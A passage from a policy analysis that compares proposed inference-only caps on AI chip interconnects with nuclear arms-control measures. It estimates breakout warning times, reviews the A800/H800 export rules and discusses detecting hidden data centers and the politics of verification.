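### What honest users would lose

Reactors converted to low-enriched fuel generally worked about as well as before, but only where a dense enough fuel existed. Operators of the most demanding reactors have waited decades for such a fuel. Capped serving is easier to begin, because serving a model that fits inside one pod requires no new invention. Scher and Thiergart would allow more than 400 gigabits per second inside a pod, so the chips serving one copy of a model could still exchange data at full speed.

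How much the boundary would slow production services depends on how many chips a pod contains. These services often spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips in several servers, and sometimes over more than a hundred chips. If regulators limited each pod to one eight-chip server, many of these services would become unusably slow. With 128 chips in a pod, most would probably fit. Regulators would have to revise the pod size as models grew.

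Even a pod of the right size could lose output under heavy use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy pod of 72 chips needs about 1.4 MB per second, more than the limit they tested, even with text compressed to two bytes per token. Unless the operator compressed the text further, the pod would lose almost 30 percent of its output at full load. The effect on a large commercial service is still uncertain because the prototype was so small.

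Researchers would probably lose more than companies that only serve models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on final training runs. Much of the rest went to experiments. Some of these would fit inside a pod, but larger ones would slow down or become impossible, even if the agreement permitted them. The hardest reactors to convert were also those used by the scientists who needed the most performance.

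### Converting existing clusters

A conversion program could start with existing chips and change only the networking equipment around them, but that equipment would need testing first. The reactor program announced dates for its densest fuel long before anyone knew how to manufacture it, and missed them by more than a decade. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want trials on hardware like that of real data centers, attempts by experts to defeat the limit, and a search for permitted workloads with unusually heavy traffic. They also want tests of whether reinforcement learning can get around the limit. That last question should be answered before any large conversion effort, since the answer could change the size of the pods and the rules for loading weights.

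The program would also need a strict definition of "converted". A reactor counted as converted as soon as it held one assembly of LEU fuel, even if HEU remained on the site. A cluster with one fast link left between its pods might still be able to train models, so it should count as converted only after inspectors have checked every link.

Large clusters are the obvious place to begin a switch to inference-only hardware, whereas the reactor program mostly converted small users of HEU and left the largest for later. Smaller sites would have to follow soon after, because several data centers with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, as Scher and Thiergart warn.

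The short life of chips would help here. If every new cluster came with capped links and chips lasted about five years, most of the world's uncapped clusters would be out of date within a decade, even if nobody converted them. The reactor program is still unfinished after more than 45 years. New hardware could also contain stronger limits. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls which other chips it can exchange data with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

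Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that has the authority to grow. Nuclear inspection began with research reactors and later extended to every nuclear facility in a country. A compute program could at first cover only the largest clusters in a few countries, as long as the agreement gave inspectors a way to add the rest.

When reactors were converted to low-enriched fuel, the United States and Russia took back highly enriched uranium that operators could not easily replace. This step would be hard to copy for AI clusters. A program could remove a cluster's fast switches and cables, but these are commercial products that a government could buy again.

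## Can limits on links between chips do what limits on cascades did?

Limits on links between chips can do only part of what limits on cascades did. Both leave the individual machines unchanged and restrict how the owner may connect them. But the Iran deal combined its limit on cascades with caps on centrifuges and uranium, and together these were meant to give other governments about a year of warning. A government that reconnected a few thousand capped chips could train a large model in about two months.

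### Measure by measure

The table pairs the deal's main equipment measures with possible measures for AI hardware. The last column describes the situation in December 2026.

| Measure in the Iran deal | Possible measure for AI hardware | Working AI counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | A cap on chips or on their total processing power | Partly: the US limits some chip sales to China, but there is no agreed cap |
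| At most 30 cascades, in fixed configurations | Fixed pods with slow links between them | Small prototypes only |
| No crossover pipes between cascades at Fordow | No fast cables or switches between pods | Not in use, but possible now by hand |
| Spare centrifuges and pipework in monitored storage | Spare chips, cables and switches in monitored storage | No, although the seals and cameras exist |
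| Advanced centrifuges tested only in small groups, without collecting enriched uranium | Research clusters of limited size | No |
| Advance notice of design changes | Network plans filed before any rewiring | No |
| Inventory of rotor tubes and bellows | A registry of chips that starts at the factory | Partly: researchers can trace most chips to an owner, but not to a building |

The cap on machine numbers is the easiest to match, and the United States already applies a version of it without China's agreement. In January 2026 it began considering licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) explains that exporters must certify that total shipments to China won't exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users. Some researchers estimate that this would allow almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable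 chips they expect Chinese factories to make in the year. The rule limits sales but doesn't cap the total number of chips China owns.

A cap on ownership would be less intrusive to check than a limit on use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors would need only the owners' declarations and good evidence that nobody had hidden a large cluster. They wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. But a count of machines can understate their capacity. By 2025 Iran had four times the permitted number of centrifuges and twelve times the permitted capacity. Chips differ just as much in power. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. An agreement could instead count total processing power, for example in "H100-equivalents", which would measure the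 capacity of chips as separative work units measure that of centrifuges.

Fixed pods correspond to the rule that Iran's cascades stay in their current configurations. Limits on links between chips are common in proposals for governing AI through hardware. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares, five include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link). Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include a cap on chip production.

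Monitored storage would work less well for network equipment than it did for centrifuges. Iran had to make its own centrifuges, so the spares locked in storage would have taken years to replace. The owner of a capped cluster could leave the old switches under seal and buy new ones, so inspectors would have to watch the racks as well as the storeroom.

The Iran deal let a spare centrifuge leave storage only to replace one that had been confirmed as failed, and this rule applies better to chips. A pod that blocks unfamiliar chips needs a similar procedure whenever a chip breaks. The adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe could also rise in steps, just as Iran's test groups of advanced centrifuges were due to grow.

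Limits on research are the hardest to apply to AI. Iran welded pipes together so that its test centrifuges produced measurements but no enriched uranium. In AI research, the measurements often matter most, because a training method discovered on a small permitted cluster can work on a large one. Inspectors could require researchers to delete the weights after each experiment, but they couldn't confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

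Requiring advance notice of network changes would be cheap and need no new technology. An operator would file a plan of the network and wait for approval before changing it. Any cable not in the approved plan would then break the rules, even if inspectors couldn't tell what it was for. A rule of this kind let the IAEA object to the new connections at Fordow in 2023, even though the declared enrichment level hadn't changed.

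### How much warning would a cap give?

Other governments care most about how long they have to respond after they notice a violation. For a capped cluster, this is roughly:

warning time = time to reconnect + time to train − time to detect

The time to reconnect the chips and the time to detect the change both start when the owner begins removing the cap. Training starts only once reconnection is complete. If detection takes longer than reconnection and training combined, other governments find out after the model is finished.

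Suppose a country has 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in 16 pods of 128. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the same number of H800s, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. Suppose the cap makes training a hundred times slower, which is Scher and Thiergart's target, and inspectors notice a change after five days, about as long as they took at Fordow.

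The time to reconnect is a guess. If each chip needs one cable and a technician can fit one every five minutes, ten technicians could connect all 2,048 chips in about 17 working hours. Installing switches and testing the network would take longer, so a week seems a reasonable estimate for a prepared government with the equipment on site.

With the cap in place, the training run would take about fifteen and a half years. If the government removes the cap, the warning time is 7 + 57 − 5, or 59 days. A cap that slowed training a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold would give the same warning time, because the government would no longer be training under it.

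The same formula works for uranium if "train" becomes "enrich":

| Case | Time to reconnect | Time to train or enrich | Time to detect | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's permitted centrifuges, 2016 | None | About 365 days | 5 days | About 360 days |
| Iran, early 2023 | None | About 12 days | 5 days | About 7 days |
| 2,048 capped chips | 7 days | 57 days | 5 days | 59 days |
| 20,480 capped chips | 7 days | About 6 days | 5 days | About 8 days |

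The last row assumes that ten times as many chips train ten times as fast. Real clusters gain less than that, but adding chips still shortens training. A country with enough capped chips would be about as close to a finished model as Iran was to bomb material in 2023. A cap on links therefore also needs a cap on total processing power, just as Iran's enrichment limit needed a cap on the stockpile.

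Some other assumptions matter as much. An inspector who visited every two months might find the new cables only four days before the model was finished. A government that started from an existing model, with half the work already done, would cut the warning from 59 days to about 30. But DeepSeek's 57 days cover only the final run, not its earlier experiments. A government without DeepSeek's experience might need several attempts, much as Iran might have struggled with its first weapons-grade uranium.

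Governments could also use up much of the warning time deciding what the evidence means. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest responses to unclear findings, ranging from requesting an explanation to switching off some or all of the suspect clusters during an investigation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a full shutdown the most reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. None of these steps would help much against a government that had decided to leave the agreement and sent the inspectors home.

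The surest way to gain warning time is to make reconnecting slower. The closest equivalent to the pilot cascade that Iran filled with epoxy resin is a chip that can never work outside its pod. If the owner had to replace the chips and that took six months, the warning in the example would rise from 59 days to about 230. Scher and Thiergart accept that a limit meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than network equipment. They add that built-in limits would also have trouble over decades, because a government could use that time to make its own chips.

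### The A800 and the H800

The US government has already tried limiting the links between AI chips, though for a different purpose. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license if it passed a threshold for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that speed, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), so Nvidia couldn't comply by slowing the links with a software setting that customers could change back.

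Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was a version of the A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a version of the H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the processing speed that matters most for AI.

DeepSeek bought H800s and designed its training around them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards to make up for the slower links inside it. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer's calculations across several chips and needs especially fast links. It limited how many servers each token could go to at each layer and scheduled the remaining traffic to run while the chips were calculating, which hid nearly all of the delay.

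The result was one of the strongest open models of 2024, trained in about two months. The final run cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

By then the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had removed the bandwidth threshold from its test for restricted chips. It did so in October 2023, citing public comments, recent technology and the old rule's effect on national security. It kept the threshold for processing power and added one for "performance density", which relates a chip's processing power to its size. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new threshold to cover the A800 and H800. The bureau had concluded that chips just below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI.

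The change took effect on 16 November 2023 but didn't apply to chips that Nvidia had already sold. DeepSeek published V3 more than a year later.

This history shows how companies can legally get around a threshold. The manufacturer designed products just below the line, the government took a year to respond, and the customer's engineers worked around most of the limits that remained. None of this required concealment or deception. Negotiators of an agreement on inference-only hardware should expect the same from companies with good engineers and a commercial reason to try.

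DeepSeek's training run on H800s is much weaker evidence about whether a strict cap would work. The rule cut the bandwidth of the H800's links by a little more than half and did not limit the network between servers. With DeepSeek's network cards, a pod of 128 H800s could send out about 6.4 terabytes per second, roughly 50 million times Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap. The methods DeepSeek used to cope with half the bandwidth would not make up for a cut that large. No one outside the company knows how much faster the same run would have been on H100s.

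The two limits also apply to different parts of the system. The export rule slowed each chip's own links but let buyers connect as many chips as they liked, whereas an inference-only cap would leave the chips unchanged and slow the network between pods. The US government's decision to rely on processing power made sense for exports because nobody was going to inspect customers' data centers. A limit on the network becomes more practical with inspectors on site.

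### Better centrifuges and better training

Technical progress weakened the cap on Iran's centrifuges slowly. Iran ran its first cascade of IR-1s in 2006 and its first full cascades of IR-6s about fifteen years later. An IR-6 does the work of four to six IR-1s, so output per centrifuge grew by about 11 percent a year. Iran also had to build and install each new centrifuge before it gained any output from it.

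AI training improves much faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is almost a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Much of the gain comes from better algorithms and data, which developers can use on chips they have already installed.

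Such gains also reduce the traffic that training needs. In ordinary training, each pod sends one set of gradients per step, so total traffic is proportional to the number of weights times the number of steps. Computing is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If each step handles a fixed number of tokens, a method that needs a third of the computing therefore needs about a third of the traffic.

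The next table applies a threefold yearly gain to the 2,048-chip example, assuming the cap stays at its original setting and the forbidden model is always as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

| Years after the cap takes effect | Training time under the cap | Training time after reconnecting | Warning after reconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 years | 57 days | 59 days |
| 1 | 5.2 years | 19 days | 21 days |
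| 2 | 1.7 years | 6 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 7 months | 2 days | 4 days |

A patient government could stay within the cap by waiting about two and a half years for better methods and then training for eleven months at the permitted speed. The barrier would then have lasted about three and a half years instead of the fifteen it appeared to provide.

Regulators could respond by tightening the cap, but only until it began to slow permitted inference. Scher and Thiergart's cap is 125 kilobytes per second, and their example pod needs 85. If operators compressed their text from 17 bits per token to one, the pod would need only about 5. The cap could then fall by a factor of 25, enough to offset about three years of threefold annual gains. After that, regulators would have to shrink the pods or reduce the total number of chips.

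Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes the same amount of separative work whatever centrifuge is used, and that will still be true in 2040. Inspectors who knew a plant's capacity could therefore work out its breakout time. To make the same calculation for a cluster, they would also have to know the best training method available, including methods that companies keep secret.

The threefold rate may not hold. Epoch AI based the estimate on models released up to 2023 and on how well they predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. An agreement that banned some research could also slow the decline in the computing that a violation requires. Koopmanschap and Barten mention such bans but leave estimates of their effect to later work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that fixed pods will bring modest benefits in the near term, which may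 shrink quickly as distributed training improves.

The price of running models is falling faster still. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This figure shouldn't go into the table above. It reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and more efficient serving, and a model can become much cheaper to run without becoming equally cheap to train. (A developer may even spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run.)

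More efficient inference also lets honest users get more out of the same capped cluster, which makes the cap less of a burden. But higher output per chip narrows the gap between permitted traffic and training traffic, and it makes the attempts that reinforcement learning depends on easier to generate.

### Hidden chips and hidden centrifuges

All of these calculations cover only clusters that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

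Size is the main reason. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

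These sizes mean more beside the training example. If an H800 counts as one H100-equivalent, a hidden site could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in the following times:

| Size of hidden site | How easily satellites can find it | Time to repeat the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Usually, if nobody disguises it | About 12 days |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | About 4 months |
| 100 | Not by its appearance | About 3 years |

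The middle row is the most troubling because a site that looks like a hotel from above could finish within an ordinary gap between political crises. Deliberate concealment makes such sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

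Large data centers are still easier to find than centrifuge plants. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 5,000 watts per square meter, about 30 times as much as a typical centrifuge plant. The covert plant that Wood and colleagues described, with 500 square meters for the last stage of enrichment, would draw about 80 kilowatts, enough for only about 80 H100-equivalents. Those chips would need four years to repeat DeepSeek's training run.

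Uranium accounting can reveal a hidden enrichment plant because the plant has to get its uranium from somewhere. Making enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA was to check that all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate went to a declared conversion plant, so six missing tonnes would have been a reason to look for a hidden one. A hidden data center, by contrast, needs only electricity and spare parts once it has its chips. Its data and starting weights can be copies, so nothing goes missing from a declared site.

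Uranium also leaves traces, such as the particles enriched to 83.7 percent that inspectors found at Fordow. A chip holds no comparable trace of the models it has trained, and its owner can erase its memory before an inspection.

Chip accounting has a different advantage because the count can start outside the country under inspection. Iran made its own centrifuges, so the IAEA lost count of them once its monitoring stopped. Most countries have to buy advanced AI chips from the same few suppliers, and inspectors at those suppliers' factories could record every new chip by serial number. Chips are also separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of uranium in a large plant always have some error.

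The Iran deal was meant to produce a similar count from inside Iran. Annex I required Iran to list all its rotor tubes and bellows, let inspectors number them, and declare the machines that made them. The weak point was that Iran's first list might have been incomplete.

A chip registry would have the same weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That is 5 percent of the total and nearly 500 times the number DeepSeek used. An agreement that began tracking chips today would have this uncertainty until the existing chips wore out.

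Chips could eventually report their locations to inspectors, which no centrifuge can do. Nvidia has software that can show which country some of its newest chips are running in. Tang and Tran report that early versions of such tools locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That isn't precise enough to identify a building, but the tools could show that a chip had left the country where it was supposed to be, or had stopped reporting. They would miss older chips without the software, and inspectors wouldn't know whether a chip that stopped reporting was broken, switched off or stolen.

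Renting creates a problem that nuclear inspectors never had, because a government can rent chips abroad through a front company but can't enrich uranium by logging in to another country's plant. It could also spread the work over many small rentals. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran noted that if someone could split a run across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the monitoring threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to examine many more innocent customers and compare activity across accounts. Even a perfect count of the chips inside a country would miss these rentals, because the chips would be in a declared data center abroad.

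## Would governments accept such limits and keep them?

A government asked to cap its AI hardware would weigh what the cap would make it give up, what it would get in return, and what inspectors might learn while checking compliance. Worries about inspectors have helped prevent arms agreements that both sides had reason to want.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

In 2023 the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argued that two properties of a technology affect how easily governments can agree to limit it. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Battleships, for example, are easy to tell from freighters because they have heavy guns and armor. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

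Other governments need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, those inspections can reveal secrets about weapons and industries that the agreement doesn't cover. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They rated each technology high or low on both properties, counting some twice because the technology had changed over time, which gave 29 cases. They then studied the negotiations over each technology, including failed ones, to see what had hindered agreement.

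| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, at first without inspections | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

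A technology can become easier to limit over time, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

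Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as having a narrow range of uses, though its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Because the range is narrow, an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host country's army or its other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal civilian nuclear secrets but raised no concern about military secrets. They also saw inspections as a way to convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

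The evidence for the theory is limited because the ratings are judgments and only five cases fall into the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors. AI chips would probably fall into that group, so applying the theory to them is an extrapolation.

### Does a cap make a data center easier to inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. But they also write that governments can make military AI easier to recognize, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

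An inference-only cap would separate training from inference, whether the user was military or civilian. The four signs that Vaynman and Volpe use to judge distinguishability still help to assess it:

| Sign | Ordinary cluster | Capped cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Physical features | Same equipment for training and inference | Slow switches and missing cables, visible from inside the building |
| How the owner builds it | One design serves both purposes | Same chips, different network |
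| How the owner arranges it | Any number of chips linked together | Separate pods |
| Speed of conversion | Almost immediate | Perhaps a week, with parts on site |

The cap helps on all four counts, though converting a data center to training would still be fast. It would move data centers out of the dead zone and closer to warships, which have many uses but are easy to recognize. Intelligence services could watch battleships from a distance, but satellites can't see the cables inside a data center, so inspectors would still have to go inside. Reinforcement learning would also make training harder to distinguish from inference, since most of its computing looks like inference.

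The cap would not reduce integration, since the same cluster might still hold bank records, company code and military plans. But inspectors could check the cables without looking at any of these.

### What inspectors would learn

The trade-off between reassurance and secrecy is an old problem. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's earlier account, in which inspections that show one side is complying also reveal weaknesses the other could exploit in a war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that AI could make the trade-off worse over time.

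Daley starts with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

For AI, Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. The same data could show how often a company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how fast the country could mobilize its computing power. Better AI would extract more from this data, including data collected years earlier.

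A government that feared monitoring would be used for spying would share less, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says filterability is still unproven for frontier computing against a hostile state.

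A simple physical cap exposes little sensitive information. The host can review every photograph an inspector takes of the cabling, and none of them shows what the chips are computing. Inspectors would still learn how many chips the site has, and a government might refuse to let them into its most sensitive military sites. A cap that relies on a traffic alarm, like Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, exposes more, because a traffic log shows how busy a service is and when demand peaks.

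The cap does much less to settle arguments over how much checking is enough. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a compute agreement could make similar arguments about hidden radio links or secret training methods. A critic could always assume a larger reduction in training traffic than the cap allowed for.

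A cap would also require more of countries than Daley's agreement, because they would have to stop large training runs, not just declare them. Daley doubts that a leading country would accept even the weaker agreement if it expected its lead to become permanent.

### What earlier treaties suggest

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which studies nuclear disarmament, held a two-day meeting of about 60 people on what its arms control data could teach AI governance. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body 47 percent of the time.

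Those international bodies used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. Leklem and Maheshwari therefore suggest continuous remote monitoring for AI, with visits to investigate anything unusual. They want some readings to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

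Cameras and seals would suit capped hardware because they can show that someone has opened a network cabinet without recording any data from the chips. But Leklem and Maheshwari also want to collect cloud usage patterns and power data, which are closer to the records that worry Daley.

Inspections could also be hard to staff. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A physical cap would ease this problem, because checking cables takes far less expertise than judging whether a computation is dangerous.

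In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend that each government start by overseeing its own AI companies while countries build the institutions for a wider agreement. For capped hardware, this could mean writing the cap into domestic rules first, which would test the equipment before foreign inspectors arrived.

Another Uppsala team, Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100:

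| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear forces) | 58.7 |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear forces) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 |
| JCPOA | 48.8 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, in which each superpower could demand the same access from the other. The JCPOA doesn't fit this explanation well, because it came fourth even though only Iran accepted nuclear limits and inspections under the deal. Strong pressure on one country can apparently produce thorough inspections too.

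The scores depend on how the team chose to weight six features, and they don't predict how long an agreement will last. The United States left the JCPOA, and New START's renewal failed.

### What would a country get in return?

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate toward disarmament. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the treaty came out of a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Later deals offered more specific rewards, such as fuel and technical help for reactor operators and sanctions relief for Iran.

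The obvious reward for a country that gave up training is access to other countries' best models, but that access can be lost suddenly. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave European organizations, including NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and it lifted the order only on 1 July (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026, *Access is Not Safety*). Remote access to a model ends as soon as the provider blocks it, whereas a reactor can keep running on the fuel in its core after its supplier stops deliveries.

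Inference-only hardware could avoid this problem, because a country could keep the model's weights on its own capped chips. If the supplier broke its promise, the country would lose future updates but keep a working model. This would be more secure than a fuel contract, since weights don't run out. But the supplier might refuse to hand over the weights, because once they were abroad, it couldn't take them back or be sure that nobody was training them further on hidden chips.

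Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to models isn't enough, because it gives a country no say in how developers train them or keep them safe. They want mid-sized countries to build frontier models together by linking data centers across borders. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, so pooling matters. A cap on links would rule out this plan just as it starts to look possible. Under a cap, these countries might want a vote in how the remaining developers train their models, as well as permission to use them.

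The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips, which China might want and which would be the closest match to sanctions relief. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that opponents of the controls had warned they would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The United States can get less from such an offer as China's need for American chips falls. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are still many years behind, so the offer probably still has some value.

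### Limiting others and limiting oneself

The JCPOA was a deal between six powers and one country under sanctions, and none of the six had to give up any of its own centrifuges. The NPT applies more widely, but it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. In the START treaties, by contrast, the two largest nuclear powers accepted similar limits on themselves.

Vaynman and Volpe propose something like the NPT's two classes of states for military AI, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards and impose stricter rules on everyone else. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and denied India sensitive technology until 2008.

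A similar group could limit its sales to outsiders to inference-only hardware. Many countries don't train frontier models, so they would lose little today, but they would give up the chance to start. They would also see that the countries most able to build dangerous models had exempted themselves. A cap meant to stop frontier training worldwide has to bind the United States and China.

Nobody can pressure the United States or China as the six powers pressured Iran, so each would accept limits only if it valued the other's restraint. NIPP (2026), a US think tank, argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. This is a serious concern if China could cheat. But if both countries kept to the cap, the United States would keep its better models and lose only the chance to extend its lead.

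China, too, has some reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, which gives it a reason to keep training models.

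Governments would also have to decide how long the limits should last. The JCPOA's main limits had terms of 10 or 15 years, and the NPT ran for 25 years before its members made it permanent in 1995. A fixed cap on AI hardware could become mostly ineffective within about four years as training methods improve. A shorter agreement, with a new cap at each renewal, would fit the technology better but would give each government regular chances to leave.

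The two leading powers, China and the United States, aren't used to making long commitments to each other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they extended their tariff truce by two months in September 2026. Neither would rebuild its data centers because of a two-month promise. A treaty would offer more stability only if both countries ratified it. The United States, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and President Trump rejected it in 2019 (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

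Negotiators could choose equipment based on how much the two sides trust each other. Replaceable switches would suit a trial period because a country could restore its clusters if the other side cheated. Limits built into the chips could follow once the agreement had been renewed a few times.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a broader case against nuclear comparisons. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no scarce input, like enriched uranium, that governments can control. They also argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

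The first objection is strong against a ban on AI but weaker against an inference-only cap. Most of the uses at issue, such as helping people make decisions, involve running an existing model. Businesses that need to train their own large specialized models would still lose out.

On scarcity, Horowitz and Kahn point to chip smuggling into China and expect today's chipmakers to lose their dominance. They are probably right that control over chips will weaken, but nuclear controls were imperfect too. Natural uranium is fairly common, and Iran learned to build its own centrifuges. The nuclear rules still gained time and made cheating more visible, and a cap on chips could be worth having if it did the same.

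If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, small violations matter less, and inspectors need not catch them all. But regulators then have no natural place to set the limit. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the idea unproven. Supporters of a cap worry mostly about that case.

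Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies work well when everyone wants to avoid the same accidents, but they would do little to restrain a government that expected to gain by racing ahead.

Another AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This might be quicker than redesigning networks, but it would expose far more secrets than checking cables.

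### What governments have agreed so far

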